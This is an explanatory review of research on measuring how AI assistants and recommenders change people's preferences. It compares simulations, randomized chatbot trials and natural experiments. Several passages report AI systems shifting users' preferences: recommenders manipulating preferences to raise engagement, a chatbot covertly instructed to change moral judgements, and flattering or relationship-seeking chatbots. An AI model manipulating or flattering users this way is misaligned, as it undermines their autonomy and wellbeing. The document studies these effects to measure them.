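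*V*(actual) − ν₁[*V*(actual) − *V*(start)] − ν₂[*V*(actual) − *V*(natural)],

which we can rearrange as

(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) *V*(actual) + ν₁ *V*(start) + ν₂ *V*(natural).

The experiments set both weights to one third, so all three values counted equally. The recommender therefore does best by showing items that would please three versions of the user: the present one, the original one and the one who had only seen random content. This objective doesn't directly reward the recommender for keeping preferences where they were. It also adds up the scores of different versions of a person as if they used one scale, which was already a problem in the example of Bob and the conspiracy videos.

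### The simulated users

The researchers tested all this on simulated users. Each user's preference and each item was a direction on a circle. An item was worth 1 to a user whose preference pointed the same way and −1 to one whose preference pointed the opposite way. Users' preferences started near 130 degrees, and users gradually adopted preferences that they expected their feed to satisfy. They chose more consistently when their preferences were near 80 degrees, and most consistently near 270. Consistent users pick more of what they value, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving users' preferences to 270 degrees.

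The learned models used 7,500 simulated histories for training and 2,500 for checking, each 10 steps long. With random content, users stayed fairly spread out and drifted mostly towards 80 degrees. A recommender trained to maximise engagement over the whole run, with no penalty, concentrated them in the opposite region.

The table gives the total value of what users picked, averaged over 1,000 runs. The first two recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, and the last two trained on the learned model of those users. The last column gives the learned model's estimate of the values in the column before it.

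| Recommender | Engagement (actual preferences) | Value by starting preferences | Value by natural-path preferences | Estimated natural-path value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on users, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 2.05 |
| Trained on users, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| Trained on learned model, no penalty | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 1.48 |
| Trained on learned model, with penalty | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 4.41 |

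For the recommenders that trained directly on users, the penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, but raised the value of their picks, measured by natural-path preferences, from −1.09 to 4.57. Without the penalty, the recommender kept users engaged with things that, on balance, they would have disliked if they had seen only random content. The penalty worked almost as well when the recommender trained on the learned model.

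A real company would have only the estimates in the last column. These correctly put both penalised recommenders above both unpenalised ones, but they gave the unpenalised ones a positive value when the true value was negative. The errors were much smaller for the penalised recommenders, probably because much of the training data came from feeds with a broad mix of content, whereas an unpenalised recommender soon produces histories unlike any in the data. If so, a company should expect larger errors for the recommenders that most need checking.

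The simulation also favoured the method. The researchers knew the correct choice model, although using a moderately wrong one worsened the results only a little, and they designed the users so that a recommender would benefit from manipulating them. Carroll and colleagues say they can't guarantee similar results with real people, whose preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world.

### Is random content like no recommender?

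Carroll and colleagues describe the random recommender as an approximation both to the all-knowing user and to having no recommender, but these are very different. An all-knowing Nadia would have read every vacancy in the country, while a Nadia without a recommender would probably have seen fewer than she did.

Showing people random content is a reasonable way to remove a recommender's incentives, but it still influences them, as Farquhar and colleagues' simulation showed. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyse a mathematical model in which each recommendation moves the user's preferences a little towards the recommended item. If every item is equally likely to appear, all users' preferences eventually reach the average of the catalogue, wherever they started.

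Suppose Nadia browses a job site where the average vacancy would suit someone who gives money a weight of 0.65, because well-paying employers advertise more. In this model, a random feed would eventually bring her from 0.40 to 0.65, and bring a colleague down from 0.90 to the same point. If we used the result of the random feed as her baseline, it would depend on which employers advertise, and a recommender that left her at 0.40 would appear to have lowered her interest in money by 0.25.

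Real people can ignore what they see or react against it. They can also close the app, whereas the simulated users in the 2022 work had to pick something at every step. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding an option to pick nothing. Even then, the simulation would leave out what people do instead, such as calling a sister or going to bed early, and these activities may also change what they want.

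A random feed is a good comparison for measuring what a platform's selection adds for people who will use the platform anyway. It has no obvious counterpart for an assistant, since giving Nadia random replies would not approximate her life without one.

### Simulating a particular person

A newer approach is to give a language model a lot of information about one person and have it answer questions as that person would. Researchers call such a model a *digital twin*. We could ask Nadia's twin how she would have felt about the two job offers after a year without the assistant, and we would not need to specify a choice model.

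Early results looked encouraging. One study built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and reported that the twins matched people's answers to a standard survey 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers when asked again. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) then described a broader test, which built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions and compared them with the same people on 164 outcomes across 19 new studies.

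On average, the twins' answers were off by a quarter of the scale, for an accuracy of 0.748. The same language model scored 0.734 with no personal information and 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and political party. Random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only 0.20, so the twins predicted poorly who would answer high and who would answer low. The twins' answers also varied less than the real people's. For Nadia, an error of a quarter of the scale would be 0.25, nearly as large as the whole change of 0.30 we want to explain.

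This test concerned the answers people give now, but a baseline requires a prediction of how those answers would change. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) comes closer, because it compares simulated people with the later answers of the same individuals. But a simulation can do well at this without predicting any change, since most people give the same answer again. In a survey by Lin, Yin and colleagues (*Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, 2026), between 68% and 85% of people, depending on the question, gave exactly the same answer four weeks later, so a program that copied everyone's first answer would have been right that often.

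That survey did test predictions of change. The researchers asked 1,034 US adults about their finances and the economy three times between September and November 2026. They built a simulated version of each person from the first survey alone, then updated it using only public news. All three surveys took place after the language model's training data ended, so the model could not have learned the results beforehand.

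The simulation predicted group differences very well. Across 14 pairs of groups, such as people who own shares and people who don't, the predicted changes in the gap between the two groups had a correlation of 0.93 with the actual changes. It was far worse at predicting individuals. Among people who began with the same level of confidence, the correlation between predicted and actual change over eight weeks was 0.089, which is better than chance but explains less than 1% of the variation in how people changed. A statistical model trained on the actual outcomes, with extra data on personality and financial worries, reached a correlation of 0.168, which explains less than 3% of the variation.

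The simulation also did better when there was more dramatic news. The correlation for individuals was 0.005 in the first four weeks, when there was little such news, and 0.059 in the next four, which included the midterm elections and a fall in share prices. The simulation could follow people's reactions to public events, but Nadia's natural path depends heavily on private ones that the news doesn't report, such as a friend buying a house. The survey also measured economic confidence, whereas her weight on income is a preference. The study therefore supports using simulations to estimate how groups would have changed, but gives little support for using them to estimate one person's baseline.

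### Change that isn't there

Simulated people can also change too little or too much. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) tracked the topics that interested real and simulated users over three months. For real users, on average, 63% of the topics from two consecutive days appeared on only one of those days, compared with 17% for simulated users. A baseline from these simulated users would be too steady, so some ordinary drift in a real user's interests would be mistaken for an effect of the AI.

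*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* found the opposite problem in survey answers.

In that 2026 paper, real people who took a survey twice, ten days apart, switched sides of the scale's midpoint in 8.1% of cases. With one language model, standard simulated people switched in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases, although nothing had happened to them in between. With another model, most kinds of simulated people switched less often than real ones. How much a simulated baseline changes may therefore depend on which language model produced it.

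### A twin that becomes someone else

To estimate the assistant's effect, we could simulate Nadia twice from the same description, once with the assistant and once without, and compare the results. The comparison may not isolate that effect, because the two simulations may be of different people. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains that a language model fills in whatever the description leaves out, and that it uses the whole context to do so, including the treatment. In the paper's example, a simulated 30-year-old man talks with one of two health coaches. The model may make him a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language, and someone less active if the coach speaks generally.

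The researchers tested for this by asking simulated users about things a conversation shouldn't change. In one experiment, an assistant either praised or criticised a book, and the researchers then asked the simulated reader about race, citizenship and politics. With most of the language models, the answers depended on what the assistant had said about the book.

For Nadia, the best check would be her weight in January, before she had the assistant. Suppose the simulated Nadia with an assistant ends the year at 0.70 and the one without it at 0.50, but they report January weights of 0.45 and 0.38. Then 0.07 of the apparent 0.20 effect was there before the assistant arrived. The model has inferred from the missing assistant that Nadia is the kind of person who wouldn't want one. This is the backtracking described earlier, and a baseline needs an intervention instead.

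Adding details to the description often reduced the problem, especially when they were closely related to the question. General facts such as region, income and education sometimes made it worse. A description of Nadia should therefore include her January weight and her reasons for getting an assistant, but researchers can't be sure they have included everything that matters.

### Learning from a world that already has AI

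A simulation also depends on the world its data come from. A language model trained on recent text has learned from people who use AI, from their colleagues, and from text that AI wrote. If we ask it to simulate Nadia without an assistant, it will probably describe someone who lacks one while everybody around her has one. She ends at 0.50 in that world, but at 0.42 in the world without any AI. People who still avoid AI may also be unusual in other ways, and the simulated Nadia could take on their traits.

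An older model, trained on text from before AI assistants spread, would avoid some of this. But its training text would not cover the rents, wages and elections since then, which are all part of her natural path. Telling a newer model to imagine an earlier date may not help much either. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, simulated people who had answered surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic, and gave the models the date and news of the time. The models usually recognised this information, but it hardly affected how well they predicted people's answers. For one model, accuracy stayed between 0.784 and 0.788 whatever context the researchers gave it.

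The best check on these simulations would be a group of people like Nadia who actually went a year without AI. As more people use AI, such a group becomes harder to find and less like everyone else.

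## What controlled experiments with users measure

Researchers can create a comparison group by choosing at random who goes without the AI. Suppose a thousand people like Nadia want an assistant, and researchers use coin tosses to give it to half of them now and make the rest wait a year. The result of a toss doesn't depend on anyone's rent, friends or temperament, so the two halves start out alike on average, and a recession would affect both. If the average weight after a year is 0.50 among those who waited and 0.62 among those with the assistant, the assistant raised the average by about 0.12.

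The people who wait are the *control group*, and their average is an estimate of the average baseline. Its accuracy depends partly on the number of people. If the weights have a standard deviation (a common measure of how much people differ) of 0.20, chance can easily put the result off by 0.08 with 50 people in each group, but only by about 0.025 with 500.

Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but it doesn't determine what the control group does. People waiting for the assistant may use a careers forum or a rival's product, and their average is then the baseline for a world with that forum or product. In several recent experiments on chatbots, the control group used AI too.

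### Talking with an AI or reading its text

In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the control group was the 50 people who only read a text about the second dilemma. A language model had compiled the text from the outputs of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the three chatbots in the study. The text restated considerations already in the dilemma and appeared in the same chat window, without a box for replies. This group represented a world with AI-written text but no conversation with an AI.

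After each dilemma, participants rated how much they resembled people in short descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers averaged the answers about personal interests, such as achievement and new experiences, and subtracted the average for social ones, such as tradition and care for others. They then calculated

effect = change among the talkers − change among the readers.

People who talked with ChatGPT moved 0.43 points further towards personal interests than the readers did. The shift was 0.38 points with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. These shifts were about half the score's standard deviation of 0.84, or a little less. The differences between the three chatbots could be due to chance. After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the people who had talked with a chatbot differed from the readers by between −0.06 and 0.08 points, which could also be due to chance.

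About a third of this fading came from the readers, whose scores rose by 0.11 between the second and third dilemmas while the talkers' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27. At the end, the talkers still leaned slightly more towards personal interests than they had at the start, but by then the readers had drifted just as far.

This experiment doesn't show why the readers drifted. The cause may have been writing advice three times, answering questions about values, or reading the AI's text. If it was the text, that influence is part of the baseline and doesn't appear in the result. Adding a group that saw only the dilemmas would help separate these explanations. The talkers also spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma, so some of their shift may come from the extra time to think.

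By the third dilemma, the talkers' value scores also varied less from person to person than at the start, by 8% to 22% depending on the chatbot, while the readers' scores varied 12% more. The talkers had become more alike in how strongly they ranked some values above others, though they had not adopted the same ranking. Under the 2024 definition by Carroll and colleagues, a change in spread counts as influence even when the average is back at its baseline.

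### Talking with an AI about something else

In the month-long study by Shi and colleagues, the share of people who would choose a human for discussing personal issues fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. People could choose both a human and an AI. These figures compare all 981 participants before and after the study. To estimate an effect, we have to compare the three groups, which talked about personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked.

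| Assigned topic | Would choose a human, start and end | Would choose an AI, start and end |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 82.6%, 72.3% | 31.6%, 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 80.5%, 75.1% | 24.9%, 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 83.1%, 81.6% | 20.2%, 19.0% |

Personal conversations lowered the share of participants choosing a human by 8.8 percentage points compared with the non-personal group, the baseline here. Open-ended conversations, which are closest to ordinary use, lowered it by 3.9 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither figure includes any effect of daily ChatGPT use itself, because all three groups used it daily.

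The groups also differed at the start, when 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the non-personal group would have chosen an AI. Random assignment would rarely produce a gap that wide in groups of this size. One possible reason is that the researchers excluded people who had missed tasks or surveys or had hardly used the chatbot, which left only 981 of the 2,539 who enrolled. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences, but the figures for choosing a human are easier to trust because the groups began almost level on that measure. The results also come from an older version of ChatGPT, since OpenAI and MIT had already described the trial in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

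Shi and colleagues also ran two short experiments in which some participants talked with a person instead of an AI. Participants first said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then assigned them, mostly at random, to talk with one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked with the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a stranger.

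Most of that 24.6-point gap comes from the people who talked with a stranger. Before the conversations, 67.7% of the AI group and 62.2% of the stranger group preferred an AI. Afterward, that share was only 2.4 points higher in the AI group but 16.7 points lower in the stranger group. The questions before and after differed slightly, so small changes mean little. Still, a five-minute talk with a person seems to have changed more minds than a five-minute talk with an AI. A group that talked with nobody would have given a better baseline for the AI's own effect.

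### Chatbots that try to persuade

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, used each participant as their own control. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of these acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. For another four, they talked with a chatbot that discussed only subjects unrelated to morality.

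The persuasive chatbot argued for a stricter view if the first rating was below 5 and a more lenient one if it was above 5. Where it argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 about two weeks later. Where it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. The average for the control scenarios stayed at 5.4. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, so they probably hadn't noticed that one was trying to persuade them.

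The control scenarios are not an ideal baseline, because the persuasive chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway. If a person's real view of a scenario is a 5 but they happen to rate it 3 on the first day, their next rating will probably be closer to 5 whatever the chatbot tells them. The control ratings already averaged 5.4, near the middle, so they had little room to move this way. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. A more direct check would be to use a baseline of equally extreme ratings for scenarios that people had not discussed with the persuasive chatbot.

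The Hong Kong result is compatible with the fading that Rahman and colleagues found. Participants in Hong Kong rated the same scenarios again after hearing arguments about them. Rahman and colleagues looked for a change in general values after a new dilemma, and their chatbots weren't meant to persuade anyone. The Hong Kong study shows what a chatbot can do when instructed to change people's minds. It is much weaker evidence about an ordinary assistant, even though both studies compare a chatbot with something milder.

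### Warmer and more flattering chatbots

Some researchers compare versions of one chatbot. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults each talked with one of five versions every weekday. At the end, users of the relationship-seeking versions had a stronger wish for future AI companionship than users of the relationship-avoiding ones, by 5.8 points out of 100.

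The baseline here is a chatbot colder than most products. Some of the 5.8 points may come from cold versions putting people off companionship, and a comparison with an ordinary chatbot would probably give a smaller figure. The researchers placed the typical model released in 2025 at 0.28 on a scale from −1 (coldest) to 1 (warmest). The wish for companionship peaked at moderate warmth, around 0.5, so making a product a little warmer could have more effect than making it extremely warm.

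Kirk and colleagues also had 1,506 people talk with the chatbot once and answer questions a month later. These people's experience was closer to a month without the chatbot, and they wanted AI companionship less than people who had talked with it all month. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two groups, so the difference may have other causes. The people who had one conversation could presumably also keep using other AI.

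Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a randomly assigned group with no chatbot. Over three weeks, most of the 1,364 participants discussed personal matters with a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral or one that challenged them. The group with no chatbot had no task between the first and last surveys.

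Ibrahim and colleagues included a group without a chatbot, but their main results compare the chatbots with each other. People who talked with the affirming chatbot were almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than for people with the neutral chatbot. Users of the affirming chatbot were also less satisfied with their contact with other people, at 5.51 against 5.70, although they spent about as much time with others. The group without a chatbot took no weekly surveys, so it couldn't provide a weekly baseline for the inclination to seek advice. The researchers also used a second step to remove affirming language from the neutral chatbot's replies, which made that baseline more neutral than an ordinary product.

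### Taking something away

Older experiments on social media remove all or part of a product. When Twitter began to personalise its home feed with machine learning in 2016, it kept a randomly chosen group of users on a feed with the newest posts first. Huszár and colleagues used this group as the baseline in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* and found that personalisation favoured the mainstream right over the mainstream left in six of the seven countries they studied.

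The experiment removed ranking from one group's feeds and left everything else the same, including the accounts people followed. Other users still had ranked feeds, which affected what they saw and passed on. The group lasted for years, far longer than any chatbot experiment here, but the study measured which politicians' posts reached people, not whether anyone's politics changed.

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the Facebook study that Kanwal and Tran describe, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. This removed the whole product, but participants still had other apps, friends who were on Facebook, and habits from years of use. Besides politics and well-being, the researchers measured people's preference for Facebook itself. After the break, participants used it less and put a lower monetary value on it, so their earlier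 valuations had partly depended on using it.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2024) used automated accounts instead of human viewers. The accounts watched the same videos as real people until YouTube's recommendations reflected those histories. Some accounts then continued with what the real person went on to watch, while others followed the recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan material than the others.

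This method separates the viewer's choices from the recommender's, but it does not remove the recommender or any influence it had already had on the viewer's history. An automated account has no tastes that could change, so the method can measure what a recommender offers but not how it affects what people want.

### Two weeks without an assistant

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the Facebook design to AI assistants. They randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users in the United States to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, using a browser extension that blocked more than 30 services. The treatment is the absence of AI, so the 14-day group provides the baseline without AI and the one-day control group shows life with it. The control group gave up AI for a day partly to make people less likely to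 drop out or guess which answers the researchers expected.

People who went two weeks without AI became less lonely than the control group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. They also saw more people in person. Some asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from an AI. In this baseline, other people partly replace the assistant, as Nadia's sister might.

Two weeks after the experiment ended, the people who had given up AI for longer reported using it less than the control group did, and they were still less lonely. But ChatGPT records from the participants who shared them showed no clear difference in use between the groups. If the reported difference is real, using AI may create some of the demand for it, as with Facebook.

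Zhao and colleagues did not measure values, so we don't know whether two weeks without an assistant would change how much weight someone puts on income. They also recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which leaves out those most attached to it. Of the people in the two-week group who finished the final survey, 81% had followed the rules completely. The results therefore show the effect of asking people to stop, which is probably smaller than the effect of stopping.

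### Bans and interruptions

Sometimes a government or company takes an AI away from people for its own reasons, and researchers can study the result as a *natural experiment*. In 2023, people in Italy lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) used public activity on GitHub, a site where developers share code, to compare software developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal. The study covered 88,022 developers.

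People were not randomly assigned to countries, so the researchers compared changes in activity instead of levels. Suppose activity fell by 8% in Italy during the ban and by 2% in the other countries because of a holiday. The estimated effect of the ban would be a fall of 6 percentage points. This assumes that without the ban, activity in Italy would have changed as it did elsewhere, which might not be true if, for example, there was a strike only in Italy.

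Bonabi and colleagues estimated that a temporary ban on ChatGPT reduced the amount of coding work by 6.4% and developers' use of programming languages new to them by 8.4%. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code rose by 9.6%. An earlier study of the same ban, by Kreitmeir and Raschky, compared only the four days before it with the four days after and found no significant overall effect on output. The study by Bonabi and colleagues covered the eight weeks before the ban, the ban itself and the four weeks after it.

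A national ban includes some of the spillovers that experiments on individuals leave out, because it also takes the product away from many of each person's colleagues. But developers abroad kept ChatGPT, and Italians could try other tools or disguise their location, although the researchers found little sign that this affected their results. The study also measured work, which is a poor guide to preferences. Someone who stops learning a new language may want to learn it as much as before but find it too hard alone. A monthly survey of values in Italy and France, already running before the ban, would have been much more useful for estimating a baseline.

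Companies create similar opportunities when they change their products. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) catalogues such events for AI companions. Character.AI, for example, first limited users under 18 to two hours of conversation a day and later ended their open-ended chats. Researchers could compare users just under 18 with users just over 18, who are otherwise much alike. The comparison would show the effect of losing a companion, including grief or anger at the loss.

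The baseline also depends on what people do instead of using AI. In the diary study *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), knowledge workers who went without language models recorded each time they wanted to use one, how they felt and how they dealt with the task. With similar records from a control group, researchers could tell whether its members had asked a colleague, searched the web or given up, and therefore which no-AI baseline the group's average measures.

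### The designs side by side

The table lists what each comparison removed and what remained. For experiments that compare two chatbots, the "removed" column gives the feature the comparison chatbot lacked.

| Study | Removed | Still in place | For how long | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Conversation with a chatbot | AI-written text | One task of about ten minutes | Value priorities |
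| Shi and colleagues, month-long | Personal topics | Daily use of ChatGPT | 28 days | Preferred confidant |
| Shi and colleagues, short | The AI | A human stranger | 5 minutes | Preferred confidant |
| Teng and colleagues | Moral persuasion | A chatbot on other subjects | Brief talks, with a follow-up after two weeks | Moral judgements |
| Kirk and colleagues | Relationship-seeking | A colder chatbot | 4 weeks | Wish for AI companionship |
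| Ibrahim and colleagues | Affirmation | A neutral chatbot | 3 weeks | Preferred adviser, satisfaction with social contact |
| Zhao and colleagues | AI assistants | Other people's AI | 14 days | Loneliness, social contact |
| Bonabi and colleagues | ChatGPT in one country | Other AI tools, ChatGPT abroad | 4 weeks | Coding, reviewing, new languages |
| Huszár and colleagues | Personalised ranking | Followed accounts, other users' ranked feeds | Years | Reach of politicians' posts |
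| Allcott and colleagues | Facebook | Other apps, friends' use of Facebook | 4 weeks | Well-being, political views, value of Facebook |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | The viewer's choices | The recommender and the viewer's history | A series of videos | Partisanship of videos watched |

The two studies that took AI assistants away from existing users measured loneliness, social contact and work. The studies that measured values or preferences mostly gave the comparison group an AI too. Answering Nadia's question about how an assistant affected her preferences would require comparing preferences with and without one. Researchers could get closer by adding Rahman and colleagues' values questionnaire to an experiment like the one by Zhao and colleagues. This would at least estimate how two weeks without an assistant affects the values of people who are used to having one.

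### What short experiments miss

Suppose an assistant raises people's weight on income by 0.01 a month. If the standard deviation is 0.20, a one-month experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. After a year the shift has grown to 0.12, and about 45 people in each group are enough. A one-month experiment with a few hundred people could easily detect no change, even though the assistant would change people considerably over several years.

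We can't estimate a year's effect by multiplying a one-month result by twelve, because effects grow and fade at different rates. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, people at first found the relationship-seeking versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the others, but only 4 points more by the twentieth conversation. Over the same month, people became sadder about conversations ending, and their sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. A one-afternoon test would have exaggerated how much people liked those versions and missed the growing attachment. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the difference in daily social contact was still widening when the two weeks ended.

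Even a long experiment leaves out spillovers if researchers assign people one at a time. To include spillovers, they would have to assign whole workplaces or towns at random. They would need many of them, because assigning fifty workplaces of a hundred people each provides less information than assigning five thousand people separately.

Earlier use of AI is harder to remove. Nearly half of the participants in the month-long study by Shi and colleagues already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week, and a third of those in the study by Kirk and colleagues had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year. Any baseline that starts after first use includes the earlier influence. If an assistant moved everyone by 0.20 in their first year and the change lasted, an experiment that began in the second year could measure an effect of zero.

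Zhao and colleagues argue that experiments that take AI away will become more necessary as people who have never used it become rare. They found that loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, which suggests that an experiment on new users would miss some changes that come with long use. But a two-week break from AI is still different from never having used it.

Researchers have a better opportunity when an institution first introduces an assistant. If a school authority chose half of its schools at random to start a year before the rest, researchers could follow pupils from their first use of the assistant, and most of a pupil's classmates would be in the same group. Many pupils would still use AI at home, so the later schools would provide a baseline without the school's assistant, which may be quite different from a baseline without any AI.

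## Whether the path without AI should have authority

Even a perfect experiment would show only what Nadia would have wanted, and someone could still ask why that should matter. Suppose everyone agrees that her weight on income is 0.70 in December and would have been 0.45 without the assistant. The argument for judging the assistant by the 0.45 has two premises and a conclusion:

- An AI should not gain from preferences that it produced.
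- The preferences a person would have had without the AI are independent of it.
- We should therefore judge the AI's help by those preferences.

### What the argument leaves out

The first premise resembles the rule that students shouldn't mark their own exams. If the assistant has shaped what satisfies Nadia, her satisfaction is poor evidence that it helped. But we don't always object when people benefit from preferences they shaped. A piano teacher whose pupils come to love the piano sells more lessons, and few parents complain. We object when someone changes a preference in order to gain from it, or offers the pupil's satisfaction as proof that the change was good. The premise is hard to reject if it is limited to those two cases.

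The independence premise is true of Nadia's own assistant, which can't alter what would have happened without it. But her colleagues repeat what their assistants tell them about pay, so her natural path still contains AI influence. Her employer or an advertiser may also have largely shaped that path, and a want isn't worth serving just because no AI created it. Still, Hayek pointed out that a want can have value even if someone else created it.

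The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises, because many standards are independent of the assistant, including Nadia's January weight, her mother's opinion and a coin toss. The argument also needs the premise that, of all the standards the AI can't influence, the natural path represents the person best.

Carroll and colleagues give the usual reason for believing this, which is that people's outlooks also progress without AI. They imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If it keeps acting on those early wishes, it may encourage the patterns even if he was bound to question them later. A chatbot that followed his natural path would stop encouraging them when he would have begun to doubt them. But if Charlie would never have doubted them on his own, the natural path is no better for him than his starting preferences.

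### The cost of holding people to the past

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models what happens when assistants hold people to their earlier values. Each simulated person has an assistant that keeps a running estimate of the person's values. Random exploration, neighbours and the social environment all change those values. The environment pulls them towards whatever works best in current conditions, while the assistant pulls them towards its estimate, which is always slightly out of date because it averages over the past.

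In the simplest case, there is one person, and the best values move at a constant speed *v*. Let *w* be the strength of the environment's pull, α the strength of the assistant's pull and λ the rate at which the assistant updates its estimate. The estimate trails the person by *v*/λ, so the assistant drags the person back by α*v*/λ at each step. To keep up, the person needs a pull from the environment that cancels this drag and also supplies the speed *v*. So *w* × lag = *v* + α*v*/λ, which gives

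lag = (*v*/*w*) × (1 + α/λ).

With the model's default settings (*v* = 0.002, *w* = 0.05, α = λ = 0.1), the person trails the best values by 0.08, compared with 0.04 without the assistant's pull. If α rises to 0.5, the lag grows to 0.24. If α stays at 0.1 and updating is faster (λ = 0.5), the lag falls to 0.048.

The person may not notice any of this. The gap between the person and the assistant's estimate is *v*/λ, or 0.02 at the default settings, however strong the assistant's pull is. The assistant therefore seems to fit equally well however far behind they both are. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". When they simulated a sudden, extreme change in the environment, simulated people with a weak pull from their assistants recovered quickly. Those with a strong pull remained badly adapted and kept using their assistants heavily.

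Without the assistant's pull, a person follows their natural path, so the model favours that path over their earlier preferences. But this depends on the assumption that the environment moves in the right direction. If a society were eroding human rights protections, the natural path would be dangerous and, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, holding people to their earlier values might protect them.

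The model also gives everyone an assistant with the same settings and leaves out people who react against pressure. Its assistants only pull people back towards their past, whereas Nadia's moved her somewhere new. The results therefore show how lock-in could work, but not how much of it real assistants cause.

In one extension, institutions also adapt to what people value. If people pull on institutions as strongly as the environment pulls on people, the paper's formula implies that norms change at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce, and at a third of that speed once everyone has an assistant with the default settings. Someone who never used an assistant would still be adapting to norms that were changing more slowly because of other people's assistants.

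### Paths worth leaving

Suppose Nadia's natural path ends with her gambling every night because a betting company has advertised to her for years. If we judged her assistant by that path, finding her better odds would count as help. Societies often try to change preferences like these. Kanwal and Tran mention schools that try to develop fairness and tolerance, and public health work on smoking. They also cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that inequality shapes what people want from work and how much obedience they accept.

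A defender of the natural path can reply that we can defer to it without approving of it, because the issue is who may correct people. If designers could override any natural preference they thought bad, a company with millions of users would decide which of its users' wishes counted. It might cure some people of gambling and make others more ambitious than they ever wanted to be. This is a good reason to forbid uninvited correction, but an assistant can still refuse to find Nadia better gambling odds without trying to change what she wants.

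Deprivation is harder to deal with, because the preferences it produces can look reasonable. In *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published in 1983), Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox thinks this because it believes it can't have the grapes, so its preferences can hardly justify keeping them from it. Yet if only preferences matter, the fox loses nothing by going without. Elster calls preferences that people adjust to what seems possible *adaptive preferences*. He also argues that if people's wants adapted completely, the aim of satisfying them would give no guidance, since whatever we did would satisfy them.

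Suppose Nadia applied for ten well-paid jobs last year, heard nothing, and concluded that money had never mattered much to her. The weight she gives money fell from 0.60 to 0.40 and would have stayed there without the assistant. At 0.40 she prefers the local job, but at 0.60 she would have preferred the city job, by 0.60 to 0.52. The assistant can write an application that gets her the city job. If we judge the assistant by her natural path, it does better not to write the application.

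This problem will be common with useful AI. On the natural path, people lack the options the AI would give them, so their preferences have adapted to a narrower set. The more an AI widens someone's options, the less useful those preferences are for choosing among them.

Some adaptation is sensible, however. A dancer who can no longer perform may deliberately cultivate a love of teaching, which Elster calls character planning and doesn't regard as a threat to autonomy. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) argues that Elster never drew a clear line between character planning and adaptive preference formation. Forming unconsciously isn't enough to make a preference adaptive, because the desire for food forms that way too. Colburn proposes that adaptive preferences depend on *covert influence*, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains them. By this test,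 Nadia's 0.40 is suspect if it depends on her not realising that the rejections caused it. If she can acknowledge their effect and still prefers her evenings, the preference is her own.

Colburn's test doesn't depend on whether the influence came from an AI. An open argument about salaries that moved Nadia by 0.30 might pass, while ten unanswered applications might fail.

### Changes that people ask for

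People go to teachers and therapists partly to change. Carroll and colleagues note that beneficial influence may be the main value of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot, so a standard that doesn't count that influence as a benefit leaves out much of what these products are for.

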